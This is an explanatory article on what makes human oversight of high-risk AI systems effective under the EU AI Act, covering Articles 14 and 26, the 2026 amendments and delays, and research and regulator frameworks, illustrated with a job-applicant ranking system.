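# When human oversight of AI counts as effective under the EU AI Act

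## What does the AI Act require, of whom and from when?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The Act grades uses of AI by risk. It bans nine practices, attaches transparency duties to some other uses and leaves most systems largely alone. High-risk AI systems rank below the banned practices and face the Act's heaviest requirements, including human oversight. Under Article 14, companies must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, but the Act does not define "effectively".

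### Which systems count, and who is responsible

An AI system can become high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). First, it is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU legislation in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Medical devices are the standard example. Second, it is in principle high-risk if it is intended for one of the uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, employment and credit. The examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include exam scoring, credit scoring and "CV-sorting software for recruitment".

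Suppose an employer receives 400 job applications a day and uses a system that ranks them. One recruiter oversees the system, and can see the ranking, open any application, and move a candidate up or down before a shortlist goes to the hiring manager. In an eight-hour day with no breaks and no other work, the recruiter would have 72 seconds per application.

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm and the provider documents this assessment. The ranking system is very unlikely to qualify. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk under the Act, and scoring applicants on their personal data to predict their job performance is profiling.

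The software firm that developed the ranking system and sells it under its own name is the provider. The employer, which uses the system under its own authority, is the deployer. The recruiter is the overseer, the natural person to whom the employer has assigned oversight. The Act puts duties on the software firm and the employer, but none on the recruiter personally. Article 2, reproduced as amended in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever they are based.

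An employer can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, a company that sets a general chatbot to ranking applicants takes on a provider's duties, because it has changed the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. The chatbot's maker must then help the new provider, including by telling it about "known limitations and failure modes". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, introduced that wording. But the maker owes no such help if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. An employer who ignores that restriction would have to arrange effective oversight of a system whose weaknesses it may not know.

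### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The 2026 amendment did not change Article 14. The quotations here come from *Article 14*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act that gives the law as of 27 July 2026.

Under the basic requirement in paragraph 1, providers must design and develop high-risk systems, including their user interfaces, so that "they can be effectively overseen by natural persons" during use. A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company, so a second AI system that checks the ranking might be a useful tool for the recruiter but could not take the recruiter's place. The paragraph requires that effective oversight be possible ("can be"), and does not cover how well anyone actually oversees the system.

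Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise "risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", in particular those that persist although the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. In recruitment, the main such risk is discrimination. For example, a ranking that marks applicants down for gaps in their employment history may put mothers at a disadvantage even if it does not use sex as a variable. The paragraph covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. If the instructions tell the recruiter to review each shortlist, and a busy recruiter forwards the top ten unread, the provider would struggle to argue that this misuse was unforeseeable.

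Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system, where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the ranking system, a built-in measure might be a screen that displays the factors behind each score. A measure for the employer might be a rule that the recruiter reads a sample of low-ranked applications every day. In either case, the provider must identify the measure before the system goes on sale.

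Paragraph 4 turns to the people who do the overseeing. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an AI output automatically or too much;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
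- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

Points (a) to (c) concern the overseer's knowledge and state of mind, while (d) and (e) concern the overseer's power to act. Under (d), the recruiter could put a low-ranked candidate back on the shortlist, and under (e), the recruiter could switch off the ranking. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five points, so a provider can argue that one of them requires less for its own system. For example, a stop button matters more on a surgical robot than on software that sorts documents overnight.

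Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The rule does not apply to the recruiter, but it is the only part of Article 14 that sets how many people must check an output.

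### What the surrounding articles add

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life, which includes identifying the risks that oversight is meant to reduce. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that describe the system's limitations and the oversight measures.

Article 26 requires the employer to use the system according to the instructions and to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Otherwise, the employer is free to organise its own staff and resources when carrying out the measures the provider has indicated. It must also monitor how the system operates and keep any automatic logs it controls, generally for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used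 as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act). It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. If it also uses such a system on its own workforce, it must tell the workers and their representatives beforehand.

The list in Article 26 does not mention time. An employer could pick a competent recruiter, train them, give them authority to overrule the ranking, and then hand them 400 applications a day. Whether "necessary support" includes a manageable workload is open to interpretation, and much of the duty's practical value depends on the answer. The division of labour makes this harder, because the software firm will seldom know how many applications each customer's recruiters face, and the employer has to rely on the firm's instructions to understand how the ranking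 works.

Before first using a high-risk system, some deployers must also assess how it may affect fundamental rights and describe their oversight arrangements in that assessment. This duty, in Article 27, falls mainly on public bodies and private providers of public services. It would apply to a city administration that ranks applicants with such a system, but not to an ordinary private employer.

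### When the duties apply

None of the duties in Articles 9, 13, 14 and 26 applies yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, and a year later to AI in the products of Annex I. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the European Parliament and Council adopted on 8 July 2026, amended Article 113 of the Act to move these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The recruiter's employer therefore has until December 2027 to comply.

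The legislators' stated reason for the delay was that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. The Commission had proposed making the start date depend on its own finding that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and Council both rejected this in favour of fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. As the law stands, the oversight duties will begin on 2 December 2027 even if there are still no standards or guidance explaining what effective oversight is.

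Article 111(2) also exempts systems that were on the market before the relevant date from the high-risk rules, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to a type and model rather than to individual copies. If the software firm sells its first licence in November 2027 and leaves the design essentially unchanged, it can go on selling the same model for years, and neither the firm nor its customers come under Article 14 or Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Software firms tend to keep changing their products, so the exemption may be short-lived for many of them, depending on which updates count as significant.

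The content of the duty could still change for regulated products. The amendment removed machinery from the Act's direct regime, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission is to specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product legislation already protects people equally well. In those cases, it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14.

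### Who can give "effectively" a meaning

The words around "effectively" in Article 14 do little to clarify what counts as effective oversight. "Appropriate", "commensurate" and "proportionate" make the standard depend on the system, but do not give providers a way to work out what it is for theirs. Market surveillance authorities will be the first to have to judge whether oversight is effective, when they inspect a system or receive a complaint. The AI Office, part of the Commission, will generally make that judgment where a single corporate group makes both the system and its underlying general-purpose model.

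Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. It can do so only when a case reaches it, usually by referral from a national court. Since nobody can breach Article 14 before December 2027, a ruling on what "effectively" means in that article is probably years away.

The Commission can act sooner by issuing guidelines. Article 96 requires it to explain how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which include the oversight requirement, and, since the 2026 amendment, the deployer's duties in Article 26. The guidelines do not bind courts, but Addleshaw Goddard expect national authorities to follow them, and Article 99 requires member states to take them into account in their rules on penalties.

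These guidelines are late as well. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* promised two sets for 2026, one on the high-risk requirements and another on the obligations of providers and deployers. The draft that came out in May 2026 covers only classification, so it helps a company work out whether its system is high-risk, but not what to do about oversight if it is. In the summer the law firm Arendt still listed the guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and 26 under "No specific timeline". *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a list kept by the Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka, includes final guidelines only on prohibited practices, the definition of an AI system, general-purpose models and transparency. In November the Commission opened a consultation on a questionnaire for the Article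 27 assessment, which its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes as a draft. In early December 2026 there was no sign of either promised set.

Harmonised standards may matter more in practice than guidelines or judgments. These are European technical standards. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited one, the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. If the ranking system's provider had followed such a standard, an authority that thought the system's oversight tools inadequate would have to overcome that presumption. The standards are voluntary, but the European Commission calls them "decisive for legal certainty", since they help both companies and authorities know what to check. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standardisation organisations, to write them,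 but they missed their August 2025 deadline.

This route leaves a question about fundamental rights to technical committees, whose work outsiders find hard to follow. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

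## How is effective oversight defined?

Two months before the Act entered into force, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition of "effective", which the Act leaves undefined, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The seven researchers, who work in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, reason that people want oversight because it is useful, so it makes sense to judge it by how well it achieves its objective. They take the main objective to be reducing risk, which is also the aim set in Article 14(2). They accept that choosing another objective, such as accuracy or trust, might lead to a different definition.

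Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for a person to reliably reduce a risk, and call an overseer effective if and only if all four hold. Suppose the ranking system marks down an applicant who spent three years at home with small children. The recruiter must have a way to put her back on the shortlist (causal power), notice the problem and know what to do about it (epistemic access), be in a fit state to act (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

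### The four conditions

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. Formally, an overseer has it if they can establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world", which may be the system itself or the effects of its output. How much power that takes depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues suggest that the overseer of a factory robot might need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications might only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. Merely watching is never enough, and neither are "pseudo-options", which are controls that only seem to work. For example, if the recruiter moves the applicant up and saves the change, but the hiring manager's screen still loads the original ranking, the recruiter has had no effect, however informed, alert and well-meaning they are.

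Epistemic access means that overseers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They do not need to know everything, but they should understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they could intervene and what would happen if they did. Some of this knowledge is social rather than technical. A recruiter who has never considered why people have gaps in their employment history may think a low score for a gap is reasonable. Epistemic access is the only condition that fails if a recruiter has a working override, pays attention and wants a fair shortlist, but sees only a score out of 100 and cannot find out that gaps lower it.

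An overseer has self-control if they can "decide for any path of action in their decision situation" and then follow through. Sleep deprivation, intoxication or a seizure can take it away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Sterz and colleagues give the example of monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles. On the 350th application of the day, the recruiter might see that the applicant's score is wrong, know how to correct it and mean to do so, but then open the next file and forget. An overseer can act fast and still have self-control. On this view, someone who hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot would have injured a worker has still made a decision.

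The fourth condition is that the overseer has "intentions that are fitting for their role". The overseer must intend to reduce risks while giving suitable weight to other interests, so the recruiter does not have to put fairness above everything else. The recruiter fails this condition if they know why the applicant scored badly and could restore her with one click, but don't because they would rather not hire mothers. An overseer can also fail it without being prejudiced. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who, like the recruiter, has to invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite extra people who look weaker on paper, the manager has a reason to neglect the problem.

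The four conditions overlap. Epistemic access includes knowing an action that would reduce the risk, and an overseer without causal power has no such action to know. Fatigue can weaken an overseer's knowledge, self-control and intentions at once. Sterz and colleagues allow for such overlaps and list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, matching each to the conditions it usually affects. Training can support all four conditions. Time pressure harms epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, because the chance to override may pass before anyone can use it. Accountability can help or hinder oversight. Overseers who must justify their decisions may be more attentive, but those who must file a report after each override may stop overriding. These links are plausible but unproven, and Sterz and colleagues say that some need considerable empirical work.

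### Responsibility, competence and degrees

Sterz and colleagues summarize their definition of effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They adopt an account on which a person is morally responsible for something if and only if they have the power to affect it, know enough about their situation, and can decide what to do and carry it out. Those are the first three conditions of the definition, so only fitting intentions need to be added.

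Under the formula, two recruiters who leave the applicant off the shortlist can both be ineffective without both being responsible for the outcome. A recruiter whose corrections never reach the hiring manager is not responsible, but one who would rather not hire mothers is. Several people can be responsible at once. A manager at the employer who knew about the problem with gaps and could have had it fixed is also responsible.

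All this depends on the chosen account of responsibility, which the researchers warn against carrying over into law. Two of them have since used a different notion of responsibility in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), which discusses AI agents that carry out many steps without asking a person each time. The paper argues that whoever sets an agent's rules in advance must answer for what the agent does, regardless of fault, because that person had the opportunity to take precautions. This is compatible with the earlier formula because it concerns a different kind of system and a different kind of responsibility. But it means that someone could be answerable for a harm without having been an effective overseer in the 2024 sense.

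The four conditions do not include competence, which seems odd because Article 26 lists it first. Sterz and colleagues reason that a competent person, roughly speaking, knows what to do and is able to do it. Competence therefore makes an overseer more likely to meet the conditions, and they doubt that anyone could be effective without it, but they do not count it as a further condition. A training certificate would then be evidence about the recruiter, but it would not show whether the recruiter knows enough to see what is wrong with this particular ranking.

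Effectiveness comes in degrees because the factors it depends on do. One recruiter may know more about the ranking than another, or stay alert for longer. Calling an overseer "effective" means that they are effective enough for the context they work in. Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness as deliberate, since different settings demand different amounts of knowledge and power. They describe how much is enough in a given setting as an important question, but leave it open.

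### The conditions beside Articles 14 and 26

The researchers also compared their conditions with the text of the Act that Parliament approved in spring 2024. The text closely matches their conditions on power and knowledge but poorly matches the others.

| Condition | Nearest words in Article 14(4) | Nearest words in Article 26 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | (d) "disregard, override or reverse" the output; (e) a "stop" button or similar procedure | "authority" | Covers the system and its output, but not whether anyone acts on the correction |
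| Epistemic access | (a) understand "capacities and limitations"; (c) "correctly interpret" the output | "competence, training" | No mention of the system's inputs |
| Self-control | (b) "remain aware" of automation bias; (d) "decide" not to use the system | "necessary support", on a generous reading | Nothing explicit on fatigue, boredom or workload |
| Fitting intentions | None, though (b) touches on it indirectly | None | Almost the whole condition |

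The omission of inputs could determine the outcome for some job applicants. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the answers. Poor sound causes transcription errors, with more of them if English is not the applicant's first language, and these errors can lower the score. An overseer who interpreted the score correctly, as point (c) requires, but never checked the recording or the transcript would miss the problem. The problem could count as a "limitation" under point (a), and Article 26 requires deployers to make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. However, neither provision expressly requires that the overseer be able to check what went into a particular score.

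The Act leaves a gap on intentions because it regulates what people do, not why they do it. Sterz and colleagues find two indirect links between the Act and overseers' intentions. First, overseers of a reliable system may slip into "learned carelessness", where they stop making an effort because nothing has gone wrong for a while, so a measure against automation bias may also protect their intentions. Second, the penalties in Article 99 give an incentive to comply, but the threat of a fine would affect the recruiter only through how the employer responds to it.

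To Sterz and colleagues, the list in Article 14(4) looks like a loose collection of items that lawmakers found useful. The items range from a concrete stop button to an understanding of "limitations", which could mean almost anything. Automation bias is the only psychological hazard on the list, although exhaustion, hindsight bias and lack of motivation also affect overseers. Sterz and colleagues offer the four conditions as a way for standard-writers and courts to organize the list.

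### Does "sufficient" settle a real case?

The definition works in easy cases. An override that is not connected to anything is clearly insufficient, and the four conditions help to show which repair is needed. The definition is harder to apply when oversight partly works. Suppose the ranking wrongly buries 20 suitable applicants a day, and a trained, alert and well-meaning recruiter finds 12 of them. According to Sterz and colleagues, the recruiter's knowledge suffices if it is enough to achieve the relevant objectives. The objective is to reduce risk, and the recruiter has reduced it. An employer or an authority would want to know whether missing the other eight applicants each day is acceptable, but they would have to decide that before they could apply the definition.

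Legal scholars reached a similar view in the summer of 2025 at a week-long seminar on human oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science meeting centre in Germany. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports the conclusions of the seminar's legal working group, two of whose four members had helped to write the 2024 definition. The group held that legal criteria alone cannot determine whether oversight is effective, and that any threshold of "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgment about how much remaining risk is tolerable.

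The definition treats the four conditions as jointly enough for effective oversight, but the argument for them shows only that each is necessary, since a person who lacks one usually cannot reduce risks reliably. The conditions would be enough if an overseer's power and knowledge counted as "sufficient" only when the risk actually fell, but an inspector would then have to look at results before knowing whether the conditions hold. If "sufficient" means something weaker, the inspector can check the conditions in advance, but a recruiter who meets all of them might still miss most of the errors.

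### A good overseer or good oversight?

The 2024 definition is about the overseer, while Article 14 is about whether people can effectively oversee the system. Even an excellent recruiter checks only a tenth of the output if they have time to open 40 of the day's 400 applications. Some risks are also not visible in any single application. If the ranking places mothers slightly lower than fathers with the same experience, each score may look defensible, and the pattern may appear only in several weeks of figures.

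Conversely, a technician who sees the pattern and a manager who can withdraw the system may together prevent a harm that neither could prevent alone. The definition fits them awkwardly when applied to each separately, because the technician can only alert the manager, and the manager knows only what the technician passes on. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that they say little about oversight itself. Their account of responsibility does not cover groups either, though they think it could be adapted to do so.

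*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes people whose contribution a decision requires from people who can correct a process that would otherwise run by itself. A recruiter is a "gate" if no shortlist goes out until they approve it, and a "switch" if it goes out unless they step in. Baum and Laux classify the oversight that the law requires as a switch role, and add that the person in that role must also be prepared and able to intervene effectively. A recruiter who approves each shortlist is part of the decision process, and may not be much of an independent check on it. One person can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux consider this a design problem that needs specific remedies.

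Gaube and colleagues, whose framework grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, move further from the idea of a single overseer. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, often spread across an organisation, in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risks. They separate three layers of oversight, which they illustrate with a system that scores job interviews. A hiring manager checks individual applicants in real time, using a tool that warns of poor audio and transcription errors. A technician monitors aggregate figures, such as shifts in the ratings of different groups, and compliance officers assess whether reported problems are really fairness problems. The hiring manager can ignore a score and assess the applicant independently, while the technician and the compliance officers can stop the scoring altogether.

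This arrangement could catch the pattern that the recruiter cannot see. However, when the researchers filled in their own template for the hiring case, they noticed a risk that the two formally designated overseers would each leave problems to the other.

### Where the later frameworks agree and differ

Two public bodies have published their own non-binding criteria. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), issued a guideline on Article 14 in December 2025 to help companies until harmonised standards arrive. Three months earlier, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). This document covers automated decisions made with or without AI and states that it does not offer a legal interpretation.

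The EDPS, AESIA and the Dagstuhl researchers all treat oversight as a way to reduce risk and want overseers who understand the system and can override it. They differ on whether to define effectiveness by conditions or by results. The EDPS defines effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" and treats the four conditions as necessary for it. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, the four conditions "shape" effectiveness, but oversight is effective only when it has reduced the risks sufficiently. Under any of these views, oversight is not effective if a recruiter meets every condition but still misses most of the errors. AESIA comes closest to a definition in its introduction, where it requires that people have control over the system and be able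 to manage its risks. Otherwise it goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, sorting the five points of paragraph 4 into understanding (a and c) and autonomy (b, d and e).

Self-control is the least settled of the four conditions. At Dagstuhl, two of the 2024 researchers presented a three-condition version that replaced causal power and self-control with "sufficient control and power", although the seminar's summary lists all four. The EDPS replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override a decision when appropriate, and is mainly concerned about pressure from superiors. It cites Poland's employment services, which used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to override the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. The choice of word matters in practice because a recruiter who is too frightened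 to move the applicant needs protection from reprisals, while one who is too exhausted needs fewer applications.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes the authority to halt a system without risk of reprisal, a maximum workload for each shift, and a rule that operators do nothing else while overseeing. The EDPS wrote it as a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not as a test of legal compliance. It covers workload, which Article 26 does not mention, but leaves each institution to set the maximum.

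There is no consensus on whether effective oversight depends on the overseer's intentions. The EDPS keeps intentions as a necessary condition and applies it to Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued automated welfare debt notices between 2016 and 2019. By its account, staff had in theory both the power and the understanding to stop wrong notices, but management put volume before accuracy and many notices went out without proper review. This could equally be called a failure of the organisation, and the EDPS partly does so, since it does not want individual operators to be solely responsible for meeting the conditions. Gaube and colleagues reduce intentions to "willingness", one element of an overseer's capability alongside skills and authority. AESIA sets no condition on intentions, as one would expect from a guideline that follows the wording of Article 14.

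Researchers also disagree about whether the burden of intervening matters. Sterz and colleagues treat an unattractive option as a real one, so a recruiter who could switch off the ranking in the busiest week of the year has causal power, however disruptive that would be. Gaube and colleagues consider effort, delay and economic cost when they ask whether an intervention is feasible. Their approach seems closer to working life, where people may not press a stop button if it would set the company's hiring back a week. It also makes oversight harder to assess, because an inspector has to find out how much effort, delay and expense an intervention would involve.

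AESIA relies most heavily on individual approval. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many, and it is wary of correcting them later. The ranking system would then need 400 approvals a day, and the guideline sets no limit on how many one person may handle. In its passage on automation bias, the agency also places final responsibility on the people who interact with the system. Under the 2024 formula, the recruiter would bear that responsibility only if they had the power, knowledge and self-control to do something about a bad ranking.

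AESIA's guideline includes a way to test whether staff can catch a system's mistakes. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes in test environments, and the deployer records how its staff respond. In the guideline's medical example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice the mistake, mark it and enter the right dose. An equivalent test for the recruiter might put a strong applicant at the bottom of the list.

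## What knowledge and expertise must the overseer have?

To pass a forced-error test like AESIA's, the recruiter has to know what a wrong ranking looks like. Articles 13 and 14 make the provider responsible for part of that knowledge, and Article 26 leaves the rest to the employer. The Act does not say how much the recruiter must know.

### What the provider has to explain

Under Article 14(4)(a), the software firm must enable the recruiter to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the ranking system. Sterz and colleagues think this does not necessarily require understanding every detail of the system, while AESIA wants overseers to understand its capabilities and limitations "in detail". The word "relevant" supports the narrower reading. The recruiter needs to know that career gaps lower the score, but does not need to understand the model's mathematics.

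The recruiter must also be able to "duly monitor" the system to detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. That requires some idea of what is normal. If applicants returning from parental leave usually fill five of the top 50 places and one week they fill none, the recruiter needs to know the usual figure to notice that something may be wrong. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act into questions for companies that build or use hiring systems, including which anomalies overseers must hear about, whether their training covers unsuitable input data, and what level of AI literacy they need. The answer to the last question will depend on the system.

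Point (c), on "correctly" interpreting the output, is about understanding what a score means. A score of 62 could be the estimated chance that a hiring manager would invite the applicant, or it could measure how closely the applicant resembles current staff. A recruiter who mistakes a similarity score for the chance of an invitation will take unusual candidates for weak ones. AESIA reads the point as requiring that interpretation tools exist, though a provider might argue that it need not build any because the point mentions only the tools "available".

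Most of the content has to come from the instructions for use. AESIA equates the knowledge in point (a) with the information that Article 13(3)(b) requires. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must cover:

- the accuracy the deployer can expect, how the provider measured it, and what may affect it;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk;
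- "when appropriate", how well the system performs for specific groups of people, and what input data it needs;
- "where applicable", what the system can do to explain its output, and how to interpret that output.

A provider could try to use the qualifiers to leave out the figures for specific groups. That would be hard to defend for a system that ranks job applicants, since discrimination is the main risk.

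The instructions must be "comprehensible to deployers", such as an employer, but the employer's IT department may understand a document that means little to the recruiter using the system. AESIA recommends adapting the language to each role. In its example of a system that grants social aid, officials learn in plain language how accurately the system predicts social exclusion and how evenly it treats similar families. Technicians get the same information in technical terms.

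Instructions written before a system is sold can suit a system that does one predictable thing, but an agent that searches for candidates, writes to them and drops those who answer late may take steps that the instructions don't describe. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 14(4) "naively" assumes overseers can follow a system's behaviour in real time.

### What the employer has to ensure

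Article 26(2) requires the employer to choose overseers who "have" the necessary competence, training, authority and support. On a plain reading, the recruiter needs the training before taking on the role.

The recitals, which explain the Act but are not binding, make the division between the provider's duties and the deployer's slightly less clear. Under Recital 73, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider's measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that overseers have the necessary competence and training. A software firm cannot train every customer's recruiters, but it can specify the training in its instructions and leave the employer to deliver it. *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, on ai-act-law.eu, places the duty to ensure competence on deployers and counts "an adequate level of AI literacy" as part of it.

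Article 4 of the Act deals with AI literacy and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. The 2026 amendment replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and added that they do not have to guarantee any specific level in any individual. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side. Recital 8 of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that strict duties did not suit every kind of company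 and burdened small ones most.

The amendment softened Article 4 but left the training requirement for overseers in Article 26(2) unchanged. An introductory webinar for staff may well satisfy Article 4, but an employer has not satisfied Article 26(2) if the recruiter still cannot tell what a score means. Of the two, however, only Article 4 applies until December 2027.

Regulators have said more about the form of training than about how much people should know afterwards. *AI literacy*, by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that Article 4 requires no certificate or standard course. It suggests starting with the basics of data and AI, then covering the organisation's own systems and their risks, and finally giving technical, legal or ethical training for each role. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly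 if someone is harmed. In guidance on the original Article 4, the European Commission said that employers did not have to measure what their staff knew, but it doubted that having them read the instructions would always be enough. For high-risk systems, AESIA wants training to include an evaluation of whether people have absorbed it. That seems the better approach under Article 26(2), since an employer that never checks has little basis for saying that its recruiter is competent.

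### The system, the field and the law

"Competence" covers at least three bodies of knowledge, and a recruiter who has one of them can still miss what another would reveal.

Knowledge of the system helps an overseer recognise technical failures. Suppose hiring software ranks 30 applicants near the bottom, and all of them used a two-column CV. A recruiter who has learned that the software scrambles two-column pages will suspect the layout. A colleague with 20 years in hiring but no knowledge of the software may assume the applicants are weak.

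An overseer who knows the field can catch mistakes that the system makes even when it works as its provider designed it. An applicant who claims 12 years' experience with a program released six years ago may rank first, because the system read the number correctly and scored it highly. Someone who knows the trade will notice that the claim is impossible, but a software engineer might not.

Knowledge of the law and of the rights at stake changes how the recruiter sees the penalty for career gaps. Under EU equality law, a seemingly neutral rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it objectively. A recruiter who doesn't know this could understand both the system and the job and still let the penalty stand. The instructions may disclose the penalty, and an experienced recruiter may even find it sensible, since skills become outdated.

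Points (a) and (c) of Article 14(4) are almost entirely about the system. The basis for the other two kinds of knowledge is "competence" in Article 26(2) and the aim of protecting fundamental rights in Article 14(2). AESIA adds that people who use a high-risk system must have proper training in the business process it supports. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* includes a question on whether overseers can recognise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A recruiter need not be an expert in everything, provided they know enough to recognise when to call a technician or a lawyer.

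Expertise alone is not enough either. If an employer gives a veteran recruiter the ranking without preparing them first, the recruiter is not yet an overseer as Baum and Laux use the term.

### Must the overseer be able to do the task unaided?

The Act does not say whether the recruiter must be able to select applicants without the system. One argument for requiring this is that Article 14(4)(d) covers deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, which is of little use if nobody can select applicants by hand. Another is that no warning appears when the system wrongly puts an applicant in 380th place, so only someone who recognises a good application can correct the mistake. Sterz and colleagues similarly argue that doctors with substantial expertise in a disease may be better at telling when a system has misdiagnosed it.

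The opposing argument is that checking often takes less skill than doing. A technician can find a suspicious pattern in the group figures without having hired anyone. But checking is not always easier. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed a group of AI users through three rounds of questions. In the last round, their confidence on complex problems was 63.6% for solving them alone and 59.1% for verifying the AI's help. The gap is small, and the figures are self-ratings, not measures of performance, but they don't support the idea that people find hard problems easier to check than to solve.

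It is harder to say what expertise an overseer needs when the system outperforms the experts, because if overseers had to match its performance, there might be nobody to appoint. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an opinion article on medicine, notes a growing number of publications in which AI models do better than clinicians working alone. Sterz and colleagues call it ironic that companies adopt a system to overcome human imperfections and then appoint the same imperfect humans to oversee it.

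An overseer does not have to be as accurate as the system to be useful. Suppose the system sorts 400 applicants into "shortlist" and "reject" and gets 20 wrong, while the recruiter working alone would get 40 wrong. If the recruiter replaced every decision they disagreed with, errors would double to 40. If they overrode only 15 decisions and were right about 12 of them, errors would fall from 20 to 11. With a yes-or-no decision, overrides reduce errors as long as more than half of them are right. A recruiter who is worse than the system on average can do this by intervening where the system is known to be weak.

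Design can help pick out those cases. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set holds only one answer, the decision goes through automatically; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, this made the combined decisions more accurate.

The recruiter therefore should not have to equal the system, but should at least be able to read one application and judge it without the score. Whether the software also shows them the application is a separate matter.

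### Do the overseer's skills fade?

Even a recruiter who has that ability at first may lose it. *Ontological deskilling* summarises the usual explanation, which is that when clinicians go from doing tasks to monitoring automated systems that do them, they lose chances to repeat, correct and consolidate what they know.

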